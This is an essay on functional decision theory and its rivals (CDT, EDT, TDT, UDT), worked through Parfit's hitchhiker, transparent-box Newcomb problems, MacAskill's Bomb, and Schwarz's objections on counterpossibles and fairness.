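FDT keeps the rule of maximising expected utility and changes only the meaning of "if". Let P be the agent's probabilities, G a graph of what depends on what in her model of the world, x what she has observed, and V the value of the outcome. E stands for expected value. Yudkowsky and Soares write CDT as

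CDT(P, G, x) = the act a with the highest E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x)

and FDT as

FDT(P, G, x) = the act a with the highest E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)).

ACT is what the agent's body does and OBS is what she has seen. A follower of CDT supposes that her body does something different and traces the causal effects. A follower of FDT supposes that her decision function has a different output and traces the effects on everything that depends on this output, including other people's predictions of it.

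CDT and FDT also treat observations differently. CDT's formula conditions on "OBS = x", so a hitchhiker who sees that she is in the city considers only cases in which she got there. FDT's formula uses x only as an input to her function, which has an output for each thing she might see. When she sees the city, she learns which output she is now choosing, but she still considers the cases in which she never arrived.

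The definition of the function FDT refers to FDT itself. This is not circular, because the agent doesn't have to know the output before she calculates it. She only needs a variable that stands for the output. A theorem that Stephen Kleene published in 1938 shows how to build a structure that contains an accurate description of itself.

The choice between CDT, EDT and FDT makes no difference to most everyday decisions. The three theories agree on the value of each option if nothing in the world correlates with the agent's act except through the act's effects.

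### At the cash machine

Yudkowsky and Soares apply their formula to Newcomb's problem and several of its relatives but not to the hitchhiker, though it is easy to adapt. The graph starts from the output of the hitchhiker's decision function for the input "I am in the city", which has two arrows leading from it. One goes to her forecast at the roadside, and further arrows lead from there to her expression, the driver's judgement and the ride. His judgement also depends on whether he reads her correctly, which he does 99% of the time. The other arrow goes from the output to what she does at the cash machine. An arrow also leads there from the ride, because she can reach the machine only if she gets the ride. The ride and the payment together determine how much she ends up with.

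Suppose the output is "pay". Then she predicted at the roadside that she would pay, and she could say so sincerely. There is a 99% chance that the driver believed her, in which case she gets the ride, pays and ends with $999,000. Otherwise he mistakenly thought she was lying, and she is still in the desert with nothing.

Now suppose that the output is "refuse". She forecast that she would refuse, said yes anyway, and looked like she was lying. There is a 99% chance that the driver left her by the road, and a 1% chance that he believed her and she has the full $1,000,000. The expected value is $989,010 for paying and $10,000 for refusing, so she pays. *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, a short essay on the problem, describes her roadside forecast as a model of the procedure she will use in the city. If the procedure outputs "pay", so does the model, and her "yes" is true.

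The hitchhiker pays even though she can see that she is already in the city. Yudkowsky and Soares explain a similar choice in Newcomb's problem, where an agent who follows FDT is almost certain that the closed box is full. They don't think the agent should doubt this. But when the agent considers taking both boxes, she imagines her decision function having that output, and in that case the box would probably be empty. The hitchhiker likewise has no false belief about where she is. She imagines being left in the desert in order to compare her options, and she doesn't think that her choice at the cash machine affects the past. This doesn't settle whether it is reasonable to compare them this way after she has arrived.

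In plain English, the natural answer to "What would happen if she refused?" is that she would have $1,000 more. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, makes this complaint about a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can see into the boxes. Schwarz, who had refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, found that it often treats "if she did this" and "if FDT had this output" as the same supposition. He allows that with a very reliable predictor, such sentences can also be understood by reasoning back from the act to what must have come before it. But he advises Yudkowsky and Soares to drop the claims about English and say that an agent should evaluate an act by supposing that FDT outputs it.

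The two suppositions differ in the desert. If her function outputs "refuse", she is 99% likely to be stranded, in which case she never gets the chance to refuse. So FDT evaluates refusing mostly by cases in which she doesn't refuse. This sounds like a strange way to evaluate an act, but it is a normal way to evaluate a policy. For example, a shop's generous returns policy may pay for itself through customers who buy because of it and never return anything.

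### Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes

Yudkowsky and Soares take their version of this problem from Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real* (2006). Both boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second box only if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind *after seeing that both boxes are full*. An agent who follows CDT or EDT and sees the million takes both boxes, because $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000.

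If she follows FDT, she has one output for seeing a full box and another for seeing an empty one. She sees a full box, so she is choosing the output for that case. Let q be the chance that she would take both boxes if she saw that the second was empty.

Suppose her output is to leave the $1,000. The predictor is right 99% of the time, and then the agent gets $1,000,000. When the predictor is wrong the box is empty, and she gets $1,000 with probability q. The expected value is

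0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × q × $1,000 = $990,000 + $10q.

Suppose instead that her output is to take both. The predictor wrongly fills the box 1% of the time, and the agent gets $1,001,000. Otherwise it is empty, and she again gets $1,000 with probability q. The expected value is

0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × q × $1,000 = $10,010 + $990q.

The paper prints the last line as "$110,00 + q·$990", but the first figure must be a misprint for $10,010. The correction doesn't affect the result. Taking both boxes is worth at most $11,000 and leaving the $1,000 is worth at least $990,000, so she leaves it. The expression to be maximised also includes the observation that the box is full. That seems to be a slip too, because an agent who conditioned on a full box would give no weight to an empty one, and the paper's calculation does.

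Drescher's book has a stricter version, according to Yudkowsky's online essay *Timeless Decision Theory: Problems I Can't Solve*, which retells the hitchhiker story. In this version, the predictor fills the box only if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 whether the box looks full or empty. The best policy is then to leave it in both cases, which is worth $990,000 on average. About one in a hundred people with this policy will see an empty box, leave the $1,000 anyway and get nothing.

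The formula for FDT has a weakness in this stricter version, because it settles one output at a time. Suppose the agent assumes that she would take both boxes if she saw an empty one. She then fails the predictor's test whatever she would do with a full box, so if she sees a full one she may as well take both. Likewise, if she assumes that she would take both on seeing a full box, she may as well take both on seeing an empty one. An agent could settle into this pair of choices, which is worth only $11,000. She avoids this outcome if she chooses the two outputs together, as a policy.

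Yudkowsky and Soares say they prefer a form of FDT in which the agent chooses a whole policy. They left it out for simplicity, because the difference seems to matter only in problems with several agents. Drescher's problem has just one person choosing between boxes, although the predictor could count as a second agent. The difference doesn't affect the hitchhiker, because only her output for "I am in the city" matters.

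### How close the two problems are

Yudkowsky and Soares call leaving the $1,000 "precisely equivalent" to paying the driver. The payoffs do match almost perfectly.

| | Hitchhiker | Transparent boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Expected to give up $1,000, and does | $999,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Expected to give up $1,000, and doesn't | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Not expected to give up $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |

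Every figure is $1,000 higher for the boxes than for the hitchhiker, and adding the same amount to every outcome can't change which option is best. The match is exact only if an agent who sees an empty box takes the $1,000 beside it, and a hitchhiker left in the desert has no such choice. But this difference changes the advantage of giving up the $1,000 by at most $980 out of about $980,000.

A more serious difference is that the hitchhiker made a promise, while the agent with the boxes may never have said anything to anyone. In FDT, the promise matters only because the hitchhiker's face reveals whether she will keep it. But McClennen's resolute chooser pays the driver because she resolved to, and takes both boxes if she first hears of the prediction when she sees them. Gauthier's 1994 test gives the same results. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that people who pay the driver but take both boxes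 are reacting to the way the stories are told, but someone who accepts McClennen's or Gauthier's view can give a principled reason for treating the cases differently.

Because the driver relies on the hitchhiker's own forecast, her graph contains an extra link that can fail. Under FDT she should still pay even if a tenth of her forecasts about herself are wrong. But if her forecasts had nothing to do with her later choices, or if the driver judged her by the shape of her jaw, changing the output of her decision function would not change her chance of a ride. Refusing would then save her $1,000 whenever she got a ride and make no difference otherwise, so a follower of FDT would keep the money.

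### Timeless decision theory and the evidence of having arrived

TDT adds a new kind of node to an ordinary causal diagram. The node stands for the result of an abstract computation, and the agent chooses as if she were setting it. Yudkowsky says in his essay that the theory covers the hitchhiker, Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma. He limits it to cases in which the other party's behaviour is a function of the agent's choice in that situation. The hitchhiker's case qualifies because the driver gives her a ride if he expects her to pay and leaves her if he doesn't.

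It is less clear whether a follower of TDT pays if she first takes into account that she has arrived. People who have discussed the theory online disagree. Some argue that once she knows the driver took her, paying would only lose her $1,000. Others argue that she can still ask what would have happened if her computation had come out as "refuse", and that he would still have left her in that case.

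Both sides can be right, because there are two ways to combine an observation with a supposition. In one, the hitchhiker supposes an output, traces its effects, and then discards every case in which she isn't in the city. If she supposes "refuse", the only cases left are those in which the driver misread her, and she has $1,000,000 in all of them. If she supposes "pay", she has $999,000 in every remaining case. She would therefore refuse, like a follower of CDT.

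Alternatively, she could use her arrival only to learn about things that her decision doesn't affect, such as whether the driver read her correctly today. For each possible output, she then recalculates everything that depends on it, including whether she gets the ride. Suppose she initially thought she was equally likely to pay or refuse. Given those odds, 99% of the travellers who reach the city are payers whom the driver read correctly, so she is now 99% sure that he read her correctly. If he did, he would have left her behind if she were going to refuse. Refusing is therefore worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 and paying is worth 0.99 × $999,000, so she pays even though she has taken her arrival into account.

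The exception is a hitchhiker who started out at least 99% sure that she would refuse. When she finds herself in the city, she has to conclude that the driver probably misread her. A driver who misread her would have left her behind if she had been going to pay, so she refuses. Under TDT, a hitchhiker can therefore pay even after taking her arrival into account, but only if she recalculates whether she would have got the ride and wasn't already that sure she would refuse.

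If the driver never makes mistakes, discarding the cases in which the hitchhiker isn't in the city causes another problem. No refuser ever arrives, so when the hitchhiker supposes that she refuses, she has no cases left. *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors* (2018) proposes making sense of this supposition by taking the observations a payer would have and giving them as an input to an agent who would refuse. One can then ask how a refuser would respond to the input "you are in the city", even though no refuser will ever be there.

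Recalculating whether she gets the ride works because the ride depends on her output. Yudkowsky's essay includes another problem, in which her observation doesn't depend on her output. A trustworthy predictor flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, he asks the agent for $1,000. If it lands tails, he gives her $1,000,000, but only if he predicts that she would have paid on heads. It has landed heads. Before the flip, being someone who pays had an expected value of $499,500 (half of $1,000,000 minus half of $1,000). But no output of hers would have changed how the coin landed, so once she takes heads as given, paying only loses her $1,000. Yudkowsky thought that she should pay but admitted that he had no general theory that implied this.

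### Updateless decision theory

In UDT the agent never takes the observation as given in this way. *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai, 2009) describes the decision-maker as a program, S, whose input is everything it remembers and perceives. The world is another program that runs S at certain points. For each possible output, S works out how the world program would run if S returned that output for its present input, then returns the output with the best results. If S is unsure which program describes the world, it considers several and weights them by probability.

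Dai writes out a world program for the coin problem. One for the hitchhiker might look like this:

```
wealth = 0
if driver_forecast(S, "in the city") == "pay":
    wealth = 1000000
    if S("in the city") == "pay":
        wealth = wealth - 1000
```

Here driver_forecast gives the answer that S would give, except in 1% of runs, when it gives the opposite. When S receives the input "in the city", it chooses the output with the highest average wealth over all the runs, including those in which the driver left. The calculation is the same at the cash machine as it would have been at the roadside, so she pays.

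Dai uses an urn of five red balls and five white ones to show that a program that never updates its probabilities can still learn. Before each draw, S states the probability that the next ball will be red, and it scores better the more accurate it is. The best output is always the share of red balls among those that remain, which is 5/10 at the start and 4/9 after one red ball is drawn. Someone who updated on each draw would give the same answers. The answers match because S's output for a given history of draws affects the score only in runs where that history occurs. The hitchhiker's output for "in the city" also affects runs in which she never gets there, so ignoring those runs changes the answer in her case.

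In this original version, S chooses an output for the input it has received. Later versions of UDT choose the whole policy at once, as Yudkowsky and Soares prefer to do in FDT. The hitchhiker's policy includes the entry "if in the city, pay", and at the cash machine she only has to look it up.

Dai's program needs a way to work out what would follow if S returned an output that it may not actually return. He assigns this task to a "mathematical intuition subroutine" and leaves open how it works.

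### Supposing the impossible

FDT has the same gap. If the hitchhiker's decision function returns "pay" for the input "in the city", it does so by logical necessity, just as 6288 + 1048 has to be 7336. To evaluate refusing, she must suppose that the function returns "refuse". This is a counterpossible, a supposition that something logically impossible is true.

The formula for FDT assumes that the agent already has a graph showing what would change with her decision. Pearl worked out how to infer the arrows in causal graphs from observation and experiment, but Yudkowsky and Soares say that no such account exists for logical dependence. They describe this as perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

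They considered avoiding the problem by having her ask "What if I used a different decision function?", since it is possible to use another one. But the prediction is about the function she actually uses. To keep her choice and the prediction consistent, she would have to imagine everyone who predicts her function treating it as if it behaved like the other one. She would then need to know what they would predict if her function behaved differently from the way it does, which is the original problem.

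Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians comfortably discuss what would follow if the twin prime conjecture, which says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two, were false. Yet either the conjecture or its denial is probably a contradiction. People are also fairly good at noticing when someone is predicting them and at working out how the prediction would change with their behaviour. A follower of FDT only needs to know how a prediction of her choice would differ if her function had a different output, so she doesn't need a theory of every impossible supposition.

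The comparison with mathematicians is only partly helpful. Mathematicians don't know which of their suppositions is impossible, and neither does a hitchhiker who is still deciding. But Yudkowsky and Soares expect an intelligent follower of FDT to be almost certain in advance of what the theory prescribes. When she supposes that it prescribes refusing, she is more like someone asking what would follow if 6288 + 1048 were 3159.

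Schwarz thinks the problem is much worse than they allow. He refereed the paper and recommended inviting a resubmission after major revisions, but the editors rejected it, and he then published parts of his report. One of his objections starts from proofs by contradiction. A mathematician who wants to show that there is no largest prime supposes that there is one and accepts whatever follows, including a contradiction. If the hitchhiker treats "my function returns refuse" in this way, she can prove anything from it, including both that the driver would have left her and that he would have taken her, so she cannot compare her options.

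He also argues that her probabilities would become incoherent. While she supposes that her function returns "refuse", she presumably remains certain of basic arithmetic, because otherwise she couldn't calculate anything. But arithmetic implies that the function returns "pay", so she would be certain of arithmetic and also certain that one of its logical consequences is false, which the laws of probability forbid.

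This undermines one of Yudkowsky and Soares's claims about FDT. Joyce proved that anyone whose preferences and beliefs meet certain basic conditions will maximise expected utility, and Yudkowsky and Soares say that the proof covers FDT. Schwarz replies that the proof assumes that suppositions leave probabilities coherent, and that an agent who supposes an act is then certain that she does it. The supposition that FDT outputs "refuse" fails this second condition too, because under it the hitchhiker is probably still in the desert, where she has no chance to refuse.

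Schwarz's remaining worry is about what the agent should hold fixed when she supposes that FDT has a certain output. Ordinary suppositions concern a particular event at a particular time, but FDT's output for a given input is a general fact. If she supposes that FDT has her refuse to pay the driver, it is unclear whether she can still assume that it has her take one box in Newcomb's problem. If she can't, FDT might recommend one act because of the benefits of a different act in some other situation.

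The supposition also covers other people who follow FDT. Schwarz imagines a man who is sure that having children would make him miserable, and who has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man might never have existed. He would rather exist and be miserable, so on FDT he should have children. This matters less for the hitchhiker, because other people's decisions don't affect her ride unless the driver judges her by other followers of FDT he has met.

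Yudkowsky and Soares argue that CDT is in a similar position. If the world is deterministic, an agent can perform only one act, so a follower of CDT also imagines impossible things when she weighs her options. They conclude that any principled objection to the idea that agents control the output of their decision functions applies equally to the idea that they control their acts. Schwarz denies that causal decision theorists imagine anything logically impossible. He says that when they consider taking one box, they imagine a situation in which their decision function leads them to take one box. The cases do seem different, because in a deterministic world an act the agent doesn't perform conflicts with the past and the laws of nature, while a different output from a fixed function conflicts with logic.

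### A possible way out for the hitchhiker

Schwarz asks why the agent can't suppose something more ordinary, such as "I am the kind of agent who refuses in this situation". Agents of that kind could exist, so the supposition isn't impossible. It is also enough to make the hitchhiker pay. If she were that kind of agent, the driver would probably have seen it in her face, so the two options have the same expected values as before.

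Schwarz assumes that Yudkowsky and Soares have some reason for preferring the impossible supposition, and another of their examples suggests what it may be. Two people who reason in exactly the same way play a prisoner's dilemma in separate rooms. If one of them supposes that she is a different kind of agent, her twin may stay the same and keep cooperating while she defects. If she instead supposes that the function they share has a different output, both of them change. The hitchhiker's function needs to run only in her own mind, so she doesn't need the stronger supposition.

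With the weaker supposition, the theory is much like Gauthier's original view that an act is rational if it comes from the best disposition. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz groups FDT with Justin Fisher's disposition-based decision theory and Christopher Meacham's cohesive expected utility theory. Agents who follow these theories choose acts by asking whether people disposed to do them fare well.

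Schwarz accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that an ideally rational agent could bind herself to an act in advance. At the cash machine she would then carry out her plan without deciding anything. But he doesn't think she could rationally *decide* to pay there. Followers of FDT claim she can, because they think the calculation still favours paying when she repeats it in the city.

Recent formal work has made more progress on whether agents would keep using these theories than on how to evaluate counterpossibles. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski (2025) studies when agents preserve their properties over time, which he calls "tiling". Earlier researchers studied agents who had to *prove* that their actions met some standard, and were hindered by Löb's theorem, which limits what a formal system can prove about the reliability of its own proofs. Demski sketches basic tiling results for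 agents who maximise expected utility under several versions of UDT. These results are relevant to Yudkowsky and Soares's complaint that a follower of CDT would want to abandon it before meeting the driver.

Some researchers hope to extend the updateless approach from observations to logic. An agent would choose as if she hadn't yet worked out certain logical facts, including what her own decision function returns. The hitchhiker could then consider refusing to pay as if she hadn't already ruled it out. *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, a list of unsolved problems, reports that it is unclear how to make the most obvious version of this idea work.

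## Whether arriving in the city should change the decision

A hitchhiker who follows FDT pays because, in most cases where her decision function outputs "refuse", she is still in the desert. But she knows she is in the city, and the driver can't take back the ride, so it is unclear why the fate of travellers who never got a lift should matter to her.

Schwarz raises this question about a man who is already being blackmailed. Under FDT, the man should not pay, because blackmailers rarely bother people who don't pay. Schwarz replies that avoiding blackmail "isn't on the table" any more. Likewise, the hitchhiker can no longer choose whether the driver takes her. She can have $999,000 or $1,000,000, and neither choice will put her back on the road. Schwarz admits that this isn't much of an objection. He thinks it would be insane not to pay the blackmailer, while Yudkowsky and Soares think it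 would be irrational to pay, and neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

A causal decision theorist might appeal to dominance. One act dominates another if, with the rest of the world held fixed, it is sometimes better and never worse. With the ride held fixed, refusing to pay leaves the hitchhiker $1,000 richer. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that dominance can't decide between the theories, because each theory holds different things fixed. If we hold fixed the match between the hitchhiker's choice and the driver's forecast, switching from paying to refusing makes her much poorer. They prefer to judge a theory by how well its followers do, and they give three arguments of this kind using Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, which they treat as the same choice as whether to pay the driver.

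### Binding oneself beforehand

At the roadside, a follower of CDT or EDT would willingly bind herself to pay. If the driver is 99% accurate, she should be willing to give up as much as $979,010 to do so. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it is also rational to behave, predictably, as though one had. The driver wants his fare and doesn't care whether he gets it through a contract or a free decision. A follower of FDT gets the same ride without binding herself, which takes foresight and often money. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* calls this "costless commitment". It also points out that it is odd for a rational agent to pay for fewer options when she could ignore the bad ones.

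The weakness of this argument is that binding oneself and paying have different effects. Binding herself at the roadside causes the driver to believe her, while paying in the city only costs her $1,000, so a theory that judges acts by their effects can consistently recommend the first and not the second. If someone offered the hitchhiker the same binding contract a minute after the driver had made up his mind, a follower of CDT would turn it down even if it were free. So whether she wants to bind herself depends on when we ask her, and a defender of the argument needs a reason to prefer the answer she gives before the driver decides. Parfit's drugged man also had good reason to make himself act madly, and few people conclude that his mad acts were rational.

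Yudkowsky and Soares prefer the earlier answer because they think the correct theory should endorse its own use. FDT seems to pass this test. Suppose someone at the cash machine offers the hitchhiker a pill that would make her follow CDT for the next minute. Under FDT, she considers what would follow if her decision function accepted such pills. She would have expected to refuse to pay, and the driver would probably have left her in the desert, so she declines the pill.

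But self-endorsement doesn't show that a decision theory is correct. An agent who always picks the option that comes first in the alphabet will choose "keep this rule" over "replace this rule". CDT's failure to endorse itself may still count against it.

In recent online debates about FDT, defenders of CDT have asked why the comparison lets the hitchhiker adopt FDT but not bind herself in some other way. If she can become a follower of FDT at the roadside just by deciding to, she has a way to bind herself, and CDT recommends using it. If she can't, knowing that followers of FDT get rides doesn't help her. So if she can change herself, both theories recommend the same choice in the desert. They differ on whether paying later is rational.

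### Paying not to know

Economists commonly hold that a fully rational agent should never expect new information to make her worse off. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that EDT breaks this rule. In Newcomb's problem, making the closed box transparent lowers the average winnings of EDT's followers from $990,000 to $11,000, so they would pay up to $979,000 for a blindfold. A follower of FDT does slightly better with transparent boxes, averaging $990,010, because if the predictor mistakenly leaves that box empty, she can see this and take the $1,000.

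Suppose the driver in the desert predicts what the hitchhiker will do by using a model of her that she has never seen. Before he decides whether to take her to the city, she can take a sleeping pill. She will wake up blindfolded, either in the city or still at the roadside, and must then say whether to send him $1,000 if he took her. Deciding to send it is good evidence that he took her, so a follower of EDT sends it. At the roadside, the pill and the blindfold are therefore worth as much to her as a binding contract to pay.

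This doesn't work if the driver reads her face. On waking, she would remember what she had expected to do when he questioned her. His judgement depended on that expectation, so she would learn nothing more from her decision now about whether he took her, and she would keep the money. For this to work, she would have to forget what she had expected to do as well as where she was.

The argument counts only against EDT, because a follower of CDT refuses to pay with or without the blindfold, so in this case she loses nothing by learning that she has arrived. Paying for ignorance also probably isn't always irrational. Politicians put their investments in blind trusts so that other people can trust their decisions. The knowledge would harm them only because others expect them to use it. The same is true of the hitchhiker, since once she is in the city, learning where she is lets her save $1,000.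 A defender of FDT can reply that politicians need blind trusts only because voters can't see whether they would ignore what they know, whereas the driver can see what the hitchhiker will do.

### Who ends up better off

Yudkowsky and Soares think that the other two arguments get their force from the third, which is that followers of FDT end up with more of what they want. They say that supporters of any theory should be glad to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT, because she will do well in life. They think it would be strange if parents had to hide textbooks on the *correct* theory of rationality from their children.

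Parfit would accept that a true theory might be a bad one to believe. The parents' hopes also depend on what they know. If they hear that their daughter is about to cross the desert, they should hope that she is someone who pays, but if they hear that she is safe beside the cash machine, and the figures include everything that matters to her, they should hope that she keeps the $1,000. The example therefore doesn't settle the original disagreement.

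Schwarz doubts that followers of FDT do better at all, because the answer depends on whom we compare, as Greene also pointed out. Refusers do better than payers if we count only the people who actually face the choice, but payers do far better if we count everyone who set out.

Schwarz agrees that the wider comparison makes sense for an engineer who wants to build an agent that does as well as possible over its whole life. In a reply to a reader, he prefers to ask which theory gives better results across a wide range of decision problems, however the agent came to face them. He adds that he can't prove his test is better.

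Researchers testing a drug that paramedics give in the ambulance must count the patients who die on the way to hospital, but if doctors give the drug on the ward, researchers should compare only the patients who get there. The hitchhiker pays after she arrives, which supports Schwarz's narrower comparison, but her willingness to pay affects whether the driver takes her at all. When Yudkowsky and Soares write that "Parfit's desert is stacked high with the corpses of such agents", they are counting the dead as evidence about a choice that the dead never faced, and the dispute is over whether they should.

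### MacAskill's bomb

In 2019, the philosopher William MacAskill published a critique of FDT containing an example called Bomb. You are the last person in the universe and must take one of two open boxes. The right-hand box is empty and costs $100 to take. The left-hand box is free but contains a bomb, and if you take it you will burn slowly to death. A predictor who died long ago ran a simulation of you and put the bomb there only if she predicted that you would take the right-hand box. She makes one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions. She left a note telling you that she predicted you would go right, so the bomb is on the left.

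CDT and EDT recommend going right and paying the $100, but FDT recommends going left and taking the bomb. Suppose burning to death is as bad as losing D dollars. If your decision function outputs "left" for what you now see, there is a bomb only if the predictor made a mistake, so the expected cost is D dollars divided by a trillion trillion. If it outputs "right", you almost certainly lose $100. Going left therefore has the lower expected cost unless D exceeds a hundred trillion trillion. If D is 1,000,000, the value of the hitchhiker's life in the standard numbers, the expected cost of going left is a billionth of a billionth of a dollar.

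MacAskill thinks this recommendation is plainly wrong, because you know you will burn and gain nothing by it. Defenders of FDT reply that people with this policy almost never see a bomb. Out of a trillion trillion of them, about one burns to death and the rest save $100 each. This reply again uses the engineer's measure of success, and a critic will answer that it doesn't help you, since you are already facing the bomb.

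One could also doubt the note. If you are someone who would go left, a slightly overstated record for the predictor is a far more likely explanation for the bomb than a one-in-a-trillion-trillion mistake. With D at $1,000,000, even FDT recommends paying the $100 once her error rate is above one in 10,000. Going left may seem mad because nobody could be so confident in a real predictor. But MacAskill stipulates her accuracy, so this doubt doesn't answer his objection.

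Some defenders suggest that you might be the simulation. Critics respond by stipulating that the simulation isn't conscious, and defenders reply that a simulation can't be very accurate if you can tell you aren't in it. Suppose that you can't tell, and that the simulation shows the same bomb and note. If you always go left, you will almost never see a real bomb, so on seeing one you should be nearly certain that you are in the simulation. Going left then saves the real you $100. If you always go right, you will see the bomb both in the simulation and in reality, so you should give each possibility a probability of about one half. Going left would then carry about an even chance of burning to death for the sake of $100. So this defence makes going left reasonable only for people who already expect to do it.

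Bomb is a much stronger objection to FDT than to paying the driver. The hitchhiker gives up $1,000 after receiving $1,000,000, while the person who takes the bomb gives up her life and receives nothing. Under Gauthier's 1994 test, someone can pay the driver and refuse the bomb without adopting CDT, because the test never requires people to keep an assurance that has left them worse off.

A case from the recent online debate is closer to the hitchhiker's. Everyone in the world falls into a deep sleep. A predictor who is right 99.9% of the time wakes you only if he expects that, thirty years later, you will painfully cut off your own leg for no further benefit. Thirty years have now passed, and being awake has been worth far more to you than a leg, so FDT implies that you should cut it off. Like the hitchhiker, you have already received something worth more than what you would give up. But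 you never promised anything, and nobody wants the leg. People who would pay the driver but keep the leg probably think that the hitchhiker should pay because she gave her word or owes the driver for the ride, and FDT doesn't recommend paying for either of those reasons.

### Fair problems

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no theory does best in every possible problem, since a mind reader could give $1,000,000 only to followers of EDT. They claim only that FDT seems to do at least as well as its rivals in "fair" problems, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in the problem at hand. By this standard the driver is fair and doesn't reward irrationality, because he cares only whether people will pay.

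Yudkowsky and Soares admit they can't yet define fairness precisely. Suppose someone keeps a copy of a follower of FDT and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The punishment depends only on how people act, yet the follower of FDT is always punished, while followers of other theories may escape. Yudkowsky and Soares think we should compare the FDT follower's result with that of a follower of CDT facing a copy of himself, but they know of no general method for matching problems in this way.

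Schwarz's example of the man whose father followed FDT raises a similar difficulty. Schwarz observes that followers of FDT in this situation have much worse lives than followers of CDT, who stay childless and happy. Defenders of FDT have replied that Schwarz gives the follower of each theory a father who followed FDT. If each man's father had instead followed the same theory as his son, the follower of CDT would probably never have been born. Both comparisons are possible, and fairness doesn't settle which to make.

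Schwarz also objects that it is unclear what it means for the outcome to "depend" only on the agent's behaviour. A causal decision theorist can say that Newcomb's problem is unfair because the payoff also depends on what is in the closed box, which the agent can't control. For the hitchhiker, it matters where the problem begins. If it begins at the cash machine, how much money she ends up with depends only on whether she pays, and CDT does better by $1,000. If it begins at the roadside, the outcome also depends on the driver's judgement, which according to CDT her later actions can't affect. FDT wins a fair problem only if we start at the roadside *and* accept that the driver's judgement depends, in the relevant sense, on her choice in the city. A follower of CDT rejects the second condition. Schwarz therefore seems right that nobody has given an independent test of fairness on which FDT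 always does better.

### A driver who never makes mistakes

A driver who is 99% accurate will misjudge a few people who won't pay and take them to the city, but a perfect driver will take none of them. A woman who knows her driver was perfect can therefore work out at the cash machine that she will pay, so it is hard to say what she still has to decide.

Some defenders of FDT dismiss objections to it by assuming that the driver predicts perfectly. They argue that a refuser then can't be in the city, so it is no advantage to CDT that she would be richer there. A reader made this argument in the comments on Schwarz's essay, and Schwarz answered that the predictors in all his examples are fallible. The argument fails if the driver is fallible, because refusers in the city are then rare but possible.

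If the driver predicts perfectly, a follower of EDT who finds herself in the city gives refusing to pay a probability of zero. Yudkowsky and Soares have her ignore any act with zero probability, so she pays by default, and a driver who foresees this takes her. If the driver makes even one mistake in a billion predictions, the follower can evaluate refusing, and she refuses. This odd result may come from Yudkowsky and Soares's rule rather than from EDT. Schwarz notes that many people reject the claim that a zero-probability act has no defined expected utility, and he does not see why an act with an undefined value should lose to one with a defined value.

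Yudkowsky and Soares object that when a follower of CDT imagines keeping the $1,000 after the ride, she is imagining a mistake by a driver she knows to be perfect. They concede that a follower of FDT also imagines something impossible, but say she gets a better outcome by doing so.

The usual answer to the puzzle is that she is choosing a policy. The driver needs to know what she would do in the city, so her policy must cover that situation. If her policy is to refuse to pay once she is there, she will never act on it, because the driver will leave her behind. Contracts often work like this. A penalty clause may prevent the breach it penalises, so its terms matter even if nobody ever pays the penalty.

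This comparison is limited because a breach of contract is possible even if it never happens, whereas a perfect driver cannot bring a refuser to the city. *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors* gets around this by giving a refuser the observations a payer would have, but her response depends on how she interprets them. If she is certain that the driver is perfect and that she never pays, seeing the city contradicts her beliefs. She might decide that the driver can make mistakes, and so keep her money, or that she was wrong about herself, and so pay. A simple program that looks up "in the city" in a table has a definite response, but a person who thinks about how she got there may not.

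Another reader of Schwarz's essay quoted a different reply, according to which someone who gives in to a blackmailer is almost certainly real, but someone who refuses is probably merely hypothetical. By the same reasoning, the hitchhiker should pay because, if she refuses, she is probably only a possibility that the driver considered. Schwarz answers that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical. The reply does seem mistaken if taken literally, but a more charitable reading is that it repeats the point that refusers rarely get to the city. Schwarz accepts that point but considers it irrelevant to what someone should do there.

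The paradox disappears if the driver is almost perfect, because a refuser could then reach the city. Suppose the driver makes one mistake in a million. A payer can expect about $998,999 and a refuser $1. FDT still recommends paying, and CDT still recommends refusing.

### Giving the hitchhiker a conscience

Schwarz agrees that purely selfish people might do better over their lives in a world like ours if they followed FDT. He doesn't take this as evidence that FDT is correct, because an agent can get the same benefits by caring about different things. If he wanted to design a successful agent, he would build a follower of CDT who cares what happens to others. Suppose the hitchhiker minds breaking her word as much as she would mind losing $5,000. Paying a $1,000 fare in the city is then her best option even according to CDT, and the driver can see that she will pay.

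Schwarz's agent doesn't always behave like a selfish follower of FDT. She would refuse to pay a fare of $6,000, whereas the follower of FDT would pay a 99% accurate driver up to about $989,900. But she would keep a promise to pay a driver who chose his passengers by the shape of their jaws, and the follower of FDT would not. Schwarz accepts that his agent would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but thinks this hardly matters because such situations practically never arise.

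Defenders of FDT object that Schwarz has changed the problem instead of solving it, since a hitchhiker with a conscience faces different payoffs. This is true, so we can't infer from her behaviour what the original hitchhiker should do. But it doesn't undermine his point that the success of people who pay may show only that it is useful to be honest.

### An evolutionary test

*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* reports a computer simulation intended to settle the matter. The simulation uses Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, which the paper treats as equivalent to the hitchhiker's problem. The population starts with 3,000 agents, half following CDT and half following FDT. In each generation, every agent plays 100 rounds against a predictor who is right 99% of the time, for prizes of 10,000 and 1,000. The program then copies 1% of the agents, favouring those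 that earned most, removes 1%, favouring those that earned least, and gives 0.1% a new theory at random.

Followers of FDT took over within 100 generations, as expected, since they average 9,910 per round and followers of CDT average 1,100. They spread so fast that starting with only followers of CDT made no difference to the population after 200 generations.

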